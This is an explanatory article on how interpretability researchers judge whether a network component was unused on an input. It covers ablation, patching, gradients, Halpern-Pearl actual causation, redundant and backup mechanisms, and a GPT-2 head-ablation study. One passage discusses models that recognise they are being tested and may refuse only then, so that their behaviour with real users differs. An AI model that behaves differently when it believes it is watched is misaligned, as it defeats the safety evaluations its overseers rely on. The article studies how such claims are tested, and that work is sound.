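# What it means for a model mechanism to be irrelevant on a given input

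## What "unused on this input" could mean

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, often report that some part of a network is irrelevant on a particular input. They may say that a neuron is unused when a language model answers a certain question, or that one of the model's abilities had nothing to do with a certain reply. Such a statement can mean that deleting the part leaves the output unchanged, that no permitted intervention on the part changes the output, or only that a very small change in the part would not affect the output. A part can meet one of these conditions and fail another on the same input, so a report of irrelevance is hard to assess without knowing which condition the researcher checked.

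### A network as a chain of computed values

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of arithmetic steps. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write these steps as a recursion in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. The input is a list of numbers a₀, each layer computes a new list from the previous one, aₖ = fₖ(aₖ₋₁), and the last list is the output. The intermediate numbers are the network's activations, which vary with the input. The numbers inside the functions fₖ are its weights, which stay fixed after training.

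A run is one pass along this chain on one input. The same input and weights produce the same activations, apart from rounding error, so a researcher can repeat a run, change one activation, and compare the two outputs. Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that such full control of every step is unusual. In a clinical trial, for example, it is hard to learn what would otherwise have happened to a patient.

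Most current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position the network keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds numbers to those in the list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the update as hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + attention output + MLP output, leaving out some rescaling. The attention output is a sum over several attention heads, which mostly bring in information from other positions in the text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. At the end the network converts the residual stream into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. Because heads and MLPs contribute by addition, removing one contribution means leaving it out of the sum. Later layers compute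 from that sum, though, so everything downstream may change as well.

Here, a component is any part of a network that an experimenter can alter separately, such as a neuron, an attention head, a direction in activation space (a fixed weighted combination of many activations) or a piece of a weight matrix. A mechanism is one or more components that together carry out one computation. A capability is something the model can do, such as comparing two numbers or recognising a test. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers usually define a capability by collecting a dataset of queries that exercise it. Researchers then have to find out by experiment which components the capability depends on, and they may not find all of them. Concluding from an experiment on components that a capability was not involved therefore requires two premises, that the capability depends on these components and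 that these components were unused. The tests below address only whether the components were unused.

### Ablation, patching and the gradient

Ablating a component means overwriting its value during a run while the rest of the computation proceeds normally. In this section the replacement value is always zero, although researchers also use averages and values from other inputs, and the choice can matter a lot. Ablation can also be partial, moving the value only part of the way towards its replacement.

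Patching overwrites a component's value on one input with the value it takes on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replaces one component's activation with the saved one, and watches the scores for "Rome" and "Paris". If the score for "Paris" rises, that component handles something that differs between the two prompts.

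This makes patching more targeted than ablation, so finding no effect supports only a narrow conclusion. Both prompts are in English, so a component that only registers the language of the text has roughly the same value on both. Patching it will do nothing, even if the model could not answer without it.

The gradient involves no overwriting. The derivative of the output with respect to a component is the rate at which the output changes as the component's value moves a tiny distance from where it is. If the derivative is 3, raising the value by 0.001 raises the output by about 0.003. Its attraction is cost. A separate ablation of each component takes a separate run for each, while one backward pass through the network yields the derivatives for all of them. Researchers also use the derivative to estimate what an ablation would do. For a component with value a and replacement value r, the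 estimate is

y(normal) − y(ablated) ≈ (∂y/∂a) × (a − r).

This estimate is exact when the output changes linearly with the component. Otherwise it can be badly wrong, because the slope at one point doesn't determine how the output behaves farther away.

### One input, many inputs, any input

Three claims of different strength tend to share the wording "this component is not used".

"Unused on this input" is the narrowest kind of claim and concerns one run. Joshi and colleagues phrase the question as "For this input, would changing A have changed B?" and stress that the answer does not carry over to other inputs without further assumptions.

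A researcher may instead average the effect of an ablation over a dataset. Studies of a whole task rely on averaging because it removes noise peculiar to single examples. But the average can be near zero even when the effect on individual inputs is large. Suppose ablating a component changes the output by 1 on one input in a hundred and does nothing on the rest. The average effect is 0.01, and most people would call the component unused. Or suppose the ablation raises the output by 1 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other half. The average is then zero, although the component matters on every input. Barez and colleagues list a measure in which opposite effects don't cancel. They call it behavioural coverage, and it is the share of inputs on which the effect reaches some minimum size in either direction.

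The strongest claim is that the component can never matter, so that setting it to any value, on any input, would leave the output unchanged. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) states a formal version of this for input features. If the function a network computes does not depend mathematically on a variable, the paper requires any attribution method to give that variable zero credit for the output. Inside a network, a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero is a similar case. A weaker claim is that the component never matters at any value it actually takes on a possible input. For example, a neuron might affect the output only above a threshold that no input can push it past.

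A component that can never matter is unused on every input, and a component that is unused on every input has an average effect of zero. But a component with an average effect of zero may still be used on a given input, and one that is unused on that input may be used on another.

### Four tests

"Unused" can be defined exactly in more than one way, even for a single run. In the notation used here, y(x) is the output on input x, aᵢ is the value of component i on that input, and rᵢ is its replacement value. An arrow marks an overwritten value, and S is a set of components.

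- Single-removal test: component i counts as unused if y(x; aᵢ ← rᵢ) = y(x).
- Joint-removal test: the set S counts as unused if y(x; aᵢ ← rᵢ for all i in S at once) = y(x).
- Any-combination test: the set S counts as unused if y(x; aᵢ ← rᵢ + mᵢ(aᵢ − rᵢ) for all i in S) = y(x) for every choice of the numbers mᵢ between 0 and 1.
- Gradient test: component i counts as unused if ∂y/∂aᵢ = 0 on input x.

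Each component in S has its own number mᵢ, which sets how far it is ablated. At 1 the component keeps its real value, at 0 it is fully ablated, and values in between ablate it partly. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, adopt this standard for pieces of a model's weights. They argue that if a network does not use certain pieces on an input, ablating them partly or fully, in any combination, should not harm the output.

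The any-combination test is the strictest of the four. It includes the joint-removal test, which sets every switch to 0, and the single-removal test, which sets one switch to 0 and leaves the others at 1, so a set that passes it passes both of these. The set also passes the gradient test unless a component's real value already equals its replacement value. Normally, an output that stays constant as a switch moves down from 1 has no slope there. But when the two values are equal, the switch has no effect at any setting, and the output's derivative with respect to the component's value can be anything.

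This strict standard requires many measurements, because a set of n components has 2ⁿ subsets, even before counting partial ablations. Yavuz measured all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), but 40 neurons have about a trillion subsets. Mueller concludes that testing every combination of components in a real model is infeasible, and that without doing so, a researcher has no guarantee of finding the full mechanism.

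Exact equality is also too strict for a large network, because almost any alteration changes the output at least slightly. In practice, the experimenter chooses a measure of the output and a tolerance, and treats changes smaller than the tolerance as no change. The results of all four tests depend on those choices.

### Three tiny networks

Three networks small enough to work out by hand are enough to separate most of these tests. The replacement value is zero throughout.

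The first case is redundancy. Let y = min(1, A + B), with A = B = 1 on this input. The sum is 2, which the cap reduces to y = 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network of this kind to show how methods for scoring the importance of inputs can fail. Removing A leaves min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, and removing B gives the same result. The derivative with respect to either is zero because a small change in A or B leaves the sum above the cap. Both components therefore count as unused under the single-removal test and the gradient test. But removing them together gives y = 0, so the pair fails the joint-removal test and therefore also the any-combination test.

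Under partial ablation with switches m₁ and m₂, the output is min(1, m₁ + m₂), which stays at 1 as long as the switches add up to at least 1. Dimming both components to half strength therefore leaves the output unchanged, but any further dimming lowers it. The set containing only A passes the any-combination test, as does the set containing only B, but the set containing both fails. The test thus shows that at least one of the two has to stay, and the researcher chooses which.

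With values restricted to 0 and 1, this network is the OR gate that Heimersheim and Nanda discuss. They recommend restoring components as well as removing them. If A and B both start at 0, so that y = 0, restoring either one alone raises the output to 1. Each component is therefore sufficient for the output although neither is necessary, which no single removal could have shown.

In the second network, the two components cancel. Let y = 1 + A − B, again with A = B = 1, so y = 1. Removing A gives 0, removing B gives 2, and removing both gives 1, the original output. The derivatives are 1 and −1. The joint-removal test classes the pair as unused, while the single-removal and gradient tests class each component as used. The any-combination test also classes each as used, because with switches the output is 1 + m₁ − m₂, which equals 1 only when m₁ = m₂. Bushnaq and colleagues mention this situation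 when they explain why they require more than joint removal. By their standard, two components that can be ablated together but not separately both count as important.

This may be too strict if A and B always rise and fall together and form a single mechanism, because the mechanism as a whole then adds nothing to the output and calling it unused seems fair. But somebody would have to show that A and B really are one unit. The verdict also depends on how the experimenter measures the output. Suppose that the network answers "yes" whenever y is above 0.5, and the experimenter records only the answer. Removing B raises y from 1 to 2 and the answer is still "yes", so B now passes the single-removal test. Removing A lowers y to 0 and changes the answer to "no". The two effects are equal in size but opposite in direction, and the components get opposite verdicts because only removing A takes y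 below the threshold.

The third network contains an idle unit. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is a function that returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. Let y = 1 + ReLU(A − 2), with A = 1. The argument is −1, the unit outputs zero, and y = 1. Setting A to 0 makes the argument −2 and changes nothing. Neither does any value between 0 and 1, and the derivative with respect to A is zero. All four tests agree that A is unused. Bushnaq and colleagues give the silent ReLU neuron as one of their two illustrations of what it is for a network not to use some of its parameters on an input: its output is zero, so it has no effect on anything downstream. (Their other illustration is a set of weights that respond only to directions in which the current activations have no extent.)

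However, setting A = 3 gives y = 2. None of the four tests covers this change, because it moves A away from zero instead of removing it. An ordinary patch from another input would make the same change if A were 3 on that input. So A is unused on this input, but it would be wrong to conclude that A can never matter. Mueller advises researchers to inject high activations into inactive components as well as ablate active ones, which would reveal that y depends on A in this network.

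Where one draws the boundary of the component also matters. Let R be the unit's output, so that y = 1 + R, with R = 0 on this input. Removing R changes nothing because R is already zero, but the derivative of y with respect to R is 1. This is the exception noted above, a component whose real value equals its replacement. The gradient test therefore classifies the unit's input as unused and its output as used on the same run.

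The table takes A and B as the components.

| Network and values on this input | Single removal | Joint removal | Any combination | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy: y = min(1, A + B), A = B = 1 | Unused (y stays 1) | Used (y = 0) | Used | Unused (0 and 0) |
| Cancellation: y = 1 + A − B, A = B = 1 | Used (y = 0 or 2) | Unused (y stays 1) | Used | Used (1 and −1) |
| Idle unit: y = 1 + ReLU(A − 2), A = 1 | Unused (y stays 1) | Unused (A is the only component) | Unused | Unused (0) |

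Removing components one at a time and removing them together give different results in both two-component networks. In the redundant network, removing either component alone leaves the output unchanged, so someone who tested them individually would discard both and lose the output. In the cancelling network, A and B each have an effect, but someone who only removed them together would miss this because the effects cancel.

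The single-removal and gradient columns match in all three rows only because of the examples chosen. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. The gradient is zero because the function is flat there, but setting x to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0. A component in that position counts as unused under the gradient test but as used under every test that removes it.

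### Why the choice matters

One example is the claim that a model's recognition of a test played no part in its behaviour. This matters in safety testing, since a model that refuses a harmful request only because it has recognised the test may behave differently with real users. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator has already declined to issue an alignment assessment of one leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.

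Suppose a researcher finds a direction in activation space that tracks whether the model has recognised that it is being tested. The researcher ablates it during a run in which the model refused a request, finds that the model still refuses, and reports that recognising the test was not involved. The direction was unused by the single-removal test. But the model may also represent that it is being tested in a second direction, with either direction alone enough to cause the refusal, as in the redundant network. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the general point that unchanged behaviour after an intervention may not show that a part had no role, because the behaviour may have more than one sufficient cause.

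The researcher could respond by ablating together all the components that seem connected with recognising tests. If the model still refuses, redundancy among those components can't explain the result, but cancellation could. Some of them may have pushed the model towards refusing and others towards complying, about equally, so removing them all would have little net effect.

Alternatively, the direction's activation may have stayed below the level at which it has any effect, because the prompt did not look like a test. The report is then true of that run, but a developer who relies on it for the next prompt, which may look much more like a test, is assuming something nobody has checked.

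## Two rocks and one bottle: irrelevance in causal inference

The redundant network, in which either of two components is enough for the output, has the same structure as a story that philosophers of causation have argued about for decades. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a glass bottle with perfect aim, and the bottle shatters. In one version the rocks hit together. In another, Suzy's rock hits first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later. Removing Suzy's throw would not save the bottle in either version, yet hardly anyone would call her throw irrelevant, particularly when her rock hit first. Courts face the same problem, as Halpern and Pearl show in *Causes and Explanations* with the example of two fires advancing on a house. They point out that many juries would blame the fire that burned the house down, even if the other would certainly have done so.

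### Structural causal models

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) divides the variables into exogenous ones, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous ones, each with an equation that computes it from other variables. A setting of the exogenous variables is called a context, written u. If the model has no feedback, one can solve the equations in order, so the context determines the value of every endogenous variable.

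For the simultaneous throws, let ST = 1 if Suzy throws, BT = 1 if Billy throws and BS = 1 if the bottle shatters. The equation is BS = max(ST, BT), and in the context of the story ST = BT = 1. Halpern and Pearl compare the equals sign to an assignment in a programming language, because changing ST can change BS, but changing BS does not change ST or BT. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. After do(ST = 0), the equation for BS becomes BS = max(0, BT).

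A neural network fits this description exactly. The input is the context, the activations are the endogenous variables, and the layers define the equations. Ablation and patching are both do-interventions on an activation, and they differ only in the value they set it to.

### Irrelevance under every intervention

In 1997 Galles and Pearl defined what it means for one variable to be causally irrelevant to another. Bonet (2001), in *A Calculus for Causal Relevance*, writes [x]Y(u) for the value that Y takes in context u after do(X = x). In this notation, X is irrelevant to Y given Z if

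[x, z, w]Y(u) = [x′, z, w]Y(u)

for every set W of other variables, all values x, x′, z and w, and every context u. In words, fix Z at any value, set any of the remaining variables to anything at all, and changing X still never changes Y.

Galles and Pearl also gave a probabilistic version, which *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (2024) adapts. The probabilistic version requires only that changing X leave the probabilities of Y's values the same, so it can count X as irrelevant when the deterministic version does not. Let U be a fair coin toss, and let Y be 1 exactly when X and U differ. For any given toss, changing X flips Y, but Y is 1 half the time whatever X is. The deterministic version is appropriate for a claim about a single run.

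Bonet's condition covers all contexts. One could adapt it to a single input by fixing u at that input and keeping the rest, but the result is still extremely strict. Take a unit X behind a gate G, with y = 1 + G × X, where G = 0 and X = 1 on this input. Because the gate is closed, changing X alone doesn't affect y. But W may include G, and setting G to 1 gives y = 1 + X, which depends on X. If another unit controls the gate, intervening on that unit has the same effect. Moving G into Z doesn't help, because the condition must hold for every value of Z, including the one that opens the gate. X would pass only if we held G at its actual value.

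In a layered network, restricting the test to one input makes no difference, because a component that is irrelevant on one input, in this sense, is irrelevant on all of them. Suppose that X matters on a second input, under some combination of interventions. On the first input, we can set every other activation in X's layer, at all positions in the text, to the value it had in that case, and repeat any interventions on later layers. The later layers compute only from these values, so X matters on the first input too.

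Very little in a trained network is irrelevant under this definition. Bonet proves that if Y's equation depends on X, then no choice of Z makes X irrelevant to Y. Conversely, *Agent Incentives* (2021), a paper about which variables an AI agent has reason to control, restates a result of Galles and Pearl that X is irrelevant to Y given Z if every chain of arrows from X to Y passes through Z. In a transformer that is predicting the next token, the last layer's neurons are therefore irrelevant at every position except the final one, since nothing carries their output to the prediction. Nearly every other component has a route to the output, and its value will usually affect the output under some setting of the other components. The definition therefore describes which effects the network's wiring permits, and cannot be used to say that a component had no effect during a particular run.

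### The but-for test and actual causes

The but-for test, familiar from law, requires much less. X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome if both occurred and do(X = x′), for some other value x′, would have prevented the outcome. If the only alternative value allowed is zero, this is the single-removal test. Neither throw is a but-for cause in either version of the story.

Halpern's definition of an actual cause, which modifies two earlier ones that he developed with Pearl, adds the option of freezing other variables. The events X = x, where X may be one variable or several, are an actual cause of an outcome if they meet three conditions:

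1. The events and the outcome both happened.
2. There are alternative values x′, and a (possibly empty) set W of other variables, such that setting X to x′ while holding W at the values it actually had would have prevented the outcome.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The earlier definitions also allowed W to take values it didn't actually have, so one could test Suzy's throw in a world where Billy stays at home. Halpern permits only actual values. If W is empty, the second condition is the but-for test, so any single but-for cause is also an actual cause.

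When both rocks hit at once, setting ST to 0 leaves the bottle broken, whether BT simply keeps its actual value of 1 or the experimenter holds it there. Suzy's throw alone therefore fails the second condition, and so does Billy's. Setting both to 0 saves the bottle, and setting only one does not, so the two throws together are an actual cause and each is part of one. (Halpern works through the same equations with lightning and an arsonist's match, either of which would burn down the forest.) Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, notes that Halpern later suggested treating "part of a cause" as meaning "cause". On that reading, each throw caused the shattering, although the bottle would still break if only that throw were removed.

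In the version where Suzy's rock arrives first, the model needs variables for which rock hits the bottle. Let SH = 1 if Suzy's rock hits, which happens whenever she throws. Let BH = 1 if Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits it.

| Intervention | Suzy's rock hits | Billy's rock hits | Bottle shatters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 1 |
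| Suzy does not throw, and BH stays at its actual value, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The third row makes Suzy's throw an actual cause. No such row exists for Billy's throw, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whatever he does. His throw is not part of a joint cause either, because Suzy's throw meets the second condition without it. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that lists every actual cause in a model. For this example, it lists only Suzy's throw and Suzy's hit.

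*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that checks the credit scores of men and rejects everyone else outright. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her. A man with her credit would have been rejected after the check, and a woman with good credit would have been rejected without one, so the but-for test counts neither her gender nor her credit as a cause. Under Halpern's definition, we can hold fixed that she did not fail a credit check, and a man who had not failed one would have received the loan. Her gender is therefore a cause of the rejection, but her credit is not. Similarly, the unit X in y = 1 + G × X is not an actual cause of the output while its gate is closed, although it fails the Galles-Pearl test for irrelevance. Not being an actual cause is much closer to what people usually mean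 by "unused on this input" than passing the Galles-Pearl test is.

In a network, testing Halpern's second condition means ablating the component while freezing chosen others at the activations they had in the original run. Choosing which ones to freeze is difficult because each variable can belong to the candidate cause, be frozen or be left free, which gives 3ⁿ arrangements for n variables. The algorithm of Woydt and colleagues is practical up to about 15 variables. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, handled up to 28 variables, or about 2.3 × 10¹³ arrangements, within three minutes per case by ruling out whole groups of arrangements at once. Their variables are yes-or-no features of the input, such as whether a loan applicant has a high income, whereas one layer of a language model can have thousands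 of neurons. They also found that 68.7% of their cases had more than one minimal cause, so finding one sufficient explanation doesn't show that everything outside it is unused. Urbaniak and colleagues sample combinations instead of searching all of them, and accept that sampling can miss a rare one that matters.

### The verdict depends on the chosen variables

If the model of Alice's bank had no variable for failing a credit check, her gender and her credit would form a joint cause, because she would get the loan only if both changed. Similarly, without variables for who hit the bottle, the two versions of the rock story have the same equation. Halpern shows that extra variables can also turn part of a cause into a cause. Suppose the forest-fire model has separate variables for fire from lightning alone, from the match alone and from both. If we hold "match alone" at its actual value of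 0 and remove the lightning, there is no fire, so the lightning now counts as a cause by itself.

Halpern and Pearl welcome this dependence because it turns a dispute about causes into a dispute about which model better represents the situation. In a neural network, the corresponding choice is where to draw the boundaries of the components. For example, the gradient test gave different results for the idle unit's input and its output.

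Freezing variables can also count too many things as causes. In another of Halpern's examples, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks rejoin further on. Few people would say that the flip caused the train to arrive. But if the model has a variable for each track, the flip satisfies the definition, because the train does not arrive when we hold "went left" at 0 and undo the flip. The equations are the same as those for Suzy's early rock, with Billy's throw taken for granted, so a definition based only on equations has to treat the two cases alike. Halpern responds by adding a judgement about which situations are normal. A train that fails to take the left-hand track when the switch points left counts as abnormal.

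A network might contain a component like the switch, which sends a computation along one of two routes to the same result. It seems reasonable to call that component involved when asking how the model reached its answer, but uninvolved when asking whether switching routes would have changed it. Further work on definitions may not remove this ambiguity. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that one definition is right. Beckers counts dozens of variants and doubts that comparing intuitions about examples can ever settle the matter.

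### A filter that finds nothing

Suppose a model contains a detector F that is 1 when a prompt contains a dangerous request and 0 otherwise, and that F = 1 leads the model to refuse. Someone asks for a soup recipe, so F is 0 and the model answers. Was the detector involved in producing that answer?

Ablating F to zero replaces 0 with 0, so nothing changes and F appears irrelevant. But do(F = 1) would have produced a refusal. F = 0 is therefore both a but-for cause and an actual cause of the answer, since both definitions require only that some alternative value would have prevented the outcome. The two results are compatible because the ablation compares F = 0 with itself, while the causal claim compares it with F = 1. Beckers likewise reads the requirement that a cause be necessary as a claim about contrast values. Any counterfactual verdict on a component is incomplete until the researcher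 states which values are being compared.

The choice of contrast matters for active components too. Yavuz set 12 neurons in a small language model to zero while it answered questions about capital cities, and the model's preference for the correct answer over the wrong one fell by 27%. When he instead gave the neurons their values from other capital questions, the preference barely changed. Those values are nearly the same on every question, typically varying by 0.12 around a magnitude of 2.53. The answer depends on this near-constant signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that the signal carries anything specific to the question. Setting the neurons to zero therefore reveals a dependence that using values from other questions does not. The silent filter is the reverse case, since its effect would show up if it were given a value from a dangerous prompt but not if it were set to zero.

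Mueller notes that researchers generally consider zero a principled replacement only for units whose default value is zero. The filter is such a unit, but ablating it to zero while it is silent cannot reveal anything. Urbaniak and colleagues broaden the contrast by averaging over many alternative values instead of relying on one, but the analyst still has to choose the distribution that weights them.

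Whether the filter is a cause also depends on the outcome in question. If the filter were disabled altogether, rather than set to a different value, the model would still answer the soup question, so the presence of a working filter did not cause the answer. Suppose instead that the outcome is that no dangerous text came out, and that the causal model's only other variables are whether the prompt was dangerous and whether the filter worked. Preventing that outcome takes both a dangerous prompt and a broken filter, so the harmless prompt and the working filter form a joint cause. Halpern reaches the same result for a bodyguard who puts an antidote into coffee that an assassin has decided not to poison. He finds this result "not so unreasonable" but allows that intuitions may differ, and a normality requirement could exclude it.

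### Causes that removal misses

Mueller argues that interpretability research systematically misses redundant causes because it mostly relies on but-for tests. He imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both feeding a unit that predicts country names. If either neuron alone brings the unit close to its ceiling, a search that tests one component at a time may discard both. The two neurons could behave differently on other inputs, so testing a wider range might reveal their effects.

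Suzy's early rock is a case of what philosophers call preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and a backup would have produced it if the first had failed. Mueller gives backup heads as an example in language models. These are attention heads that take over when others are removed. He writes that simple ablations would reveal the active cause, but would reveal the backup only after the active cause had been removed. This holds only if the backup is partial. Let y = A + B, where B = k × (1 − A) and A = 1. On this input B is 0 and y is 1. Ablating A raises B to k, so y becomes k. With k = 0.6 the output drops by 0.4, which reveals A. With k = 1 the output stays at 1. Ablating B changes nothing either, because B is already 0, so both components look unused. Mueller's own example has a complete backup, since he says that stopping Suzy would not save the bottle.

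Halpern's second condition identifies A as a cause even then, because ablating A while holding B at 0 gives y = 0. Ablating both also gives 0, but it would also do so if A and B were simultaneous causes, so that experiment does not show which component produced the output. Both experiments require the researcher to suspect B already.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines what this means for circuits, the small subnetworks that researchers extract to explain a behaviour. In its terms, several connections form an AND gate if all are necessary, an OR gate if any one is enough, and an ADDER gate if each contributes separately. Most methods start from a normal run, corrupt parts of it, and keep the connections whose corruption changes the output. These methods cannot recover a complete OR gate. A greedy search, which tests connections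 in turn and removes those that seem not to matter, drops whichever branch of a two-way OR gate it tests first and then finds the other necessary. Methods that estimate effects from gradients find neither branch. The opposite procedure, restoring normal values in a corrupted run, recovers OR gates but misses parts of AND gates, so Chen and colleagues combine the two. A connection may therefore be absent from a published circuit only because the search kept another branch of the same OR gate.

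### Dependence that does not carry through

A component can also affect a second component that affects the output, and still have no effect on the output itself. Mueller illustrates this with a story from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker would have died without ducking, and would not have ducked without the boulder. But survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if there had been no boulder, so counterfactual dependence is not transitive. Under Halpern's definition, as expected, the ducking caused the survival and the boulder did not, since without a boulder the hiker lives whether or not we hold the ducking fixed.

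The chain breaks because the boulder affects survival in two ways, as a threat and as a warning. Mueller reports a condition from Halpern that rules out such breaks. Dependence carries from A through B to C if A can bring about every possible value of B, and B lies on every path from A to C. Neurons and attention heads are unlikely to satisfy this condition, because the number of paths between two of them grows exponentially with the number of layers in between. The entire residual stream at the end of a layer might serve as B, but it is hard to interpret as a unit.

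He illustrates the consequence with Pythia-70M, a small language model. Marks and colleagues had earlier traced how it continues a numbered list, predicting "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. They used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as a larger number of features that are easier to interpret. The circuit they extracted contained a succession feature in layer 3, which promotes the next item in a sequence, but no features leading into it. When Mueller repeated the procedure but measured effects on the succession feature instead of on the model's prediction, the missing steps appeared. Features in the earliest layer detect particular numbers, those in the next detect sequences of numbers, and those in the one after that detect increasing sequences. A parallel chain of features detects commas at first and later only commas in lists of numbers.

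Someone who read only the original circuit might have concluded that detecting individual numbers played no part in predicting "4". But the comparison does not show why those features were missing. Their effects on the prediction may have cancelled, as in the hiker's case, or may have been too small to pass the circuit's threshold. Measuring local effects may also pick up features that reflect the chosen texts more than the way the model counts, such as the features for numbers inside citations in Mueller's new circuit. He recommends keeping at least some local dependencies when the aim is to understand how a model will generalise, but thinks that effects on the output may be enough when the aim is to edit or shrink the model.

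### How common is redundancy in language models?

Mueller anticipates the objection that missing a few components is acceptable if it keeps the search manageable. He replies that networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the missed components would be concentrated among those kinds and would distort the results. Removing components is therefore most likely to make a capability look uninvolved when the network has several redundant representations of it.

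Another objection is that the rocks and bottle example is all-or-nothing, whereas effects in networks vary in degree. Mueller agrees that graded measures make partial causes easier to handle. But a neuron can strongly affect a second neuron that strongly affects the output and still have almost no effect on the output. Researchers also tend to use a threshold to classify components as relevant or irrelevant, which brings back the all-or-nothing problem.

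He offers the most important qualification himself. When several components in a network promote the same output, their effects often add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect. As of 2024, he wrote, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous redundancy of the rock-throwing kind in a large language model, although preemption had been observed.

Yavuz's measurements support the point about addition. For the capital questions, the sum of single-neuron effects accounted for 99% of the variation in the effects of whole subsets. In a second study, on three models and questions that take two steps to answer, a scaled sum accounted for 84 to 90%. Subsets there had somewhat smaller effects than the sum of their members' effects, which suggests mild overlap, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons interacted strongly. However, Yavuz chose his neurons for their individual effects, half by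 measuring those effects and half by estimating them from gradients. Two perfectly redundant neurons would score zero by either method, so he would not have selected them. His results therefore apply to neurons that can be found by testing one at a time, and give little evidence of how many neurons such tests miss.

The second study did produce a kind of redundancy. One question leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to the answer, Scar. When Yavuz patched in activations from the simpler question of who the main character is, the model's preference shifted to Simba. Across all the questions, patching all 12 neurons in the group reversed the preference in 28 cases. In 17 of those cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it alone. If both subsets are patched at once and their effects roughly add, the new preference has two sufficient causes, and undoing either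 patch would leave it in place. But the experimenter supplied those causes, and Mueller asks whether a model's own activations are ever redundant in this way. Chen and colleagues come closer to an answer. They report that the OR gates they find in language models typically link backup paths for the same function. However, their method identifies an OR gate by comparing two searches, and if the searches differ in how readily they keep a connection, some ordinary additive connections will look like OR gates.

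## Removing single attention heads: what a null result shows

Researchers usually argue that an attention head is unimportant by ablating it alone and finding that the model performs as before. Redundancy can make this result misleading, but so can other problems with the experiment. The code may have removed something other than the head, the score may already have been too low to fall further, the replacement value may have been close to the real one, or the sample may have been too small to reveal the effect. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, checked several of these possibilities on one small model.

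### A copying task in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, or 144 heads in all. In Huang's main task, each prompt contains four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model has to supply the fourth. Huang generated 200 such prompts and, before measuring any head, split them evenly into a discovery set for choosing heads and a held-out set for evaluating them. Huang used a second task, adding two numbers between 1 and 20, to check whether the chosen heads mattered only for copying.

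The study measures accuracy, the share of prompts on which the model ranks the correct answer first, and log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer, in nats. A head's effect is the average log-probability in normal runs minus the average with that head set to zero. This is the single-removal test described earlier, averaged over a dataset. It cannot reveal redundant heads, and its results apply to the task as a whole rather than to any one prompt.

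### Where the zero goes

At each position in the text, a head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers. The layer joins the 12 lists into one list of 768, multiplies it by a matrix called the output projection, and adds the result to the residual stream. If zₕ is the list from head h and Wₕ is the part of the matrix that multiplies it, the layer adds

z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + … + z₁₂W₁₂

plus a constant. Setting zₕ to zero before the multiplication deletes one term of this sum, which is what ablating head h should mean. But it is easy to write code that intervenes after the multiplication, and zeroes 64 of the 768 numbers that the layer returns. Each of those 64 can contain contributions from all 12 heads, while most of what head h contributed sits in the other 704 and stays there. Huang found this mistake in existing code.

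Zeroing part of a layer's output instead of a head's output can hide the head's effect or create a false one. Suppose a layer has two heads, which produce the numbers z₁ and z₂, and the layer's outputs are o₁ = z₁ + z₂ and o₂ = z₁ − z₂. If z₁ = 3, z₂ = 1 and later layers use only o₂, correctly ablating the first head by setting z₁ to 0 changes o₂ from 2 to −1. Zeroing o₁ instead changes nothing that later layers use, so the head looks unused. If z₁ = 0, z₂ = 3 and later layers use only o₁, the first head contributes nothing, but zeroing o₁ lowers it from 3 to 0, so the head appears to have an effect.

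On the copying task, the effects measured with the faulty and correct methods had a correlation of 0.057 across the 144 heads, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again did not overlap. A null result from the faulty method therefore provides almost no information about the head it was meant to test. Repeating the experiment would not reveal the problem, because the code would zero the same wrong numbers every time.

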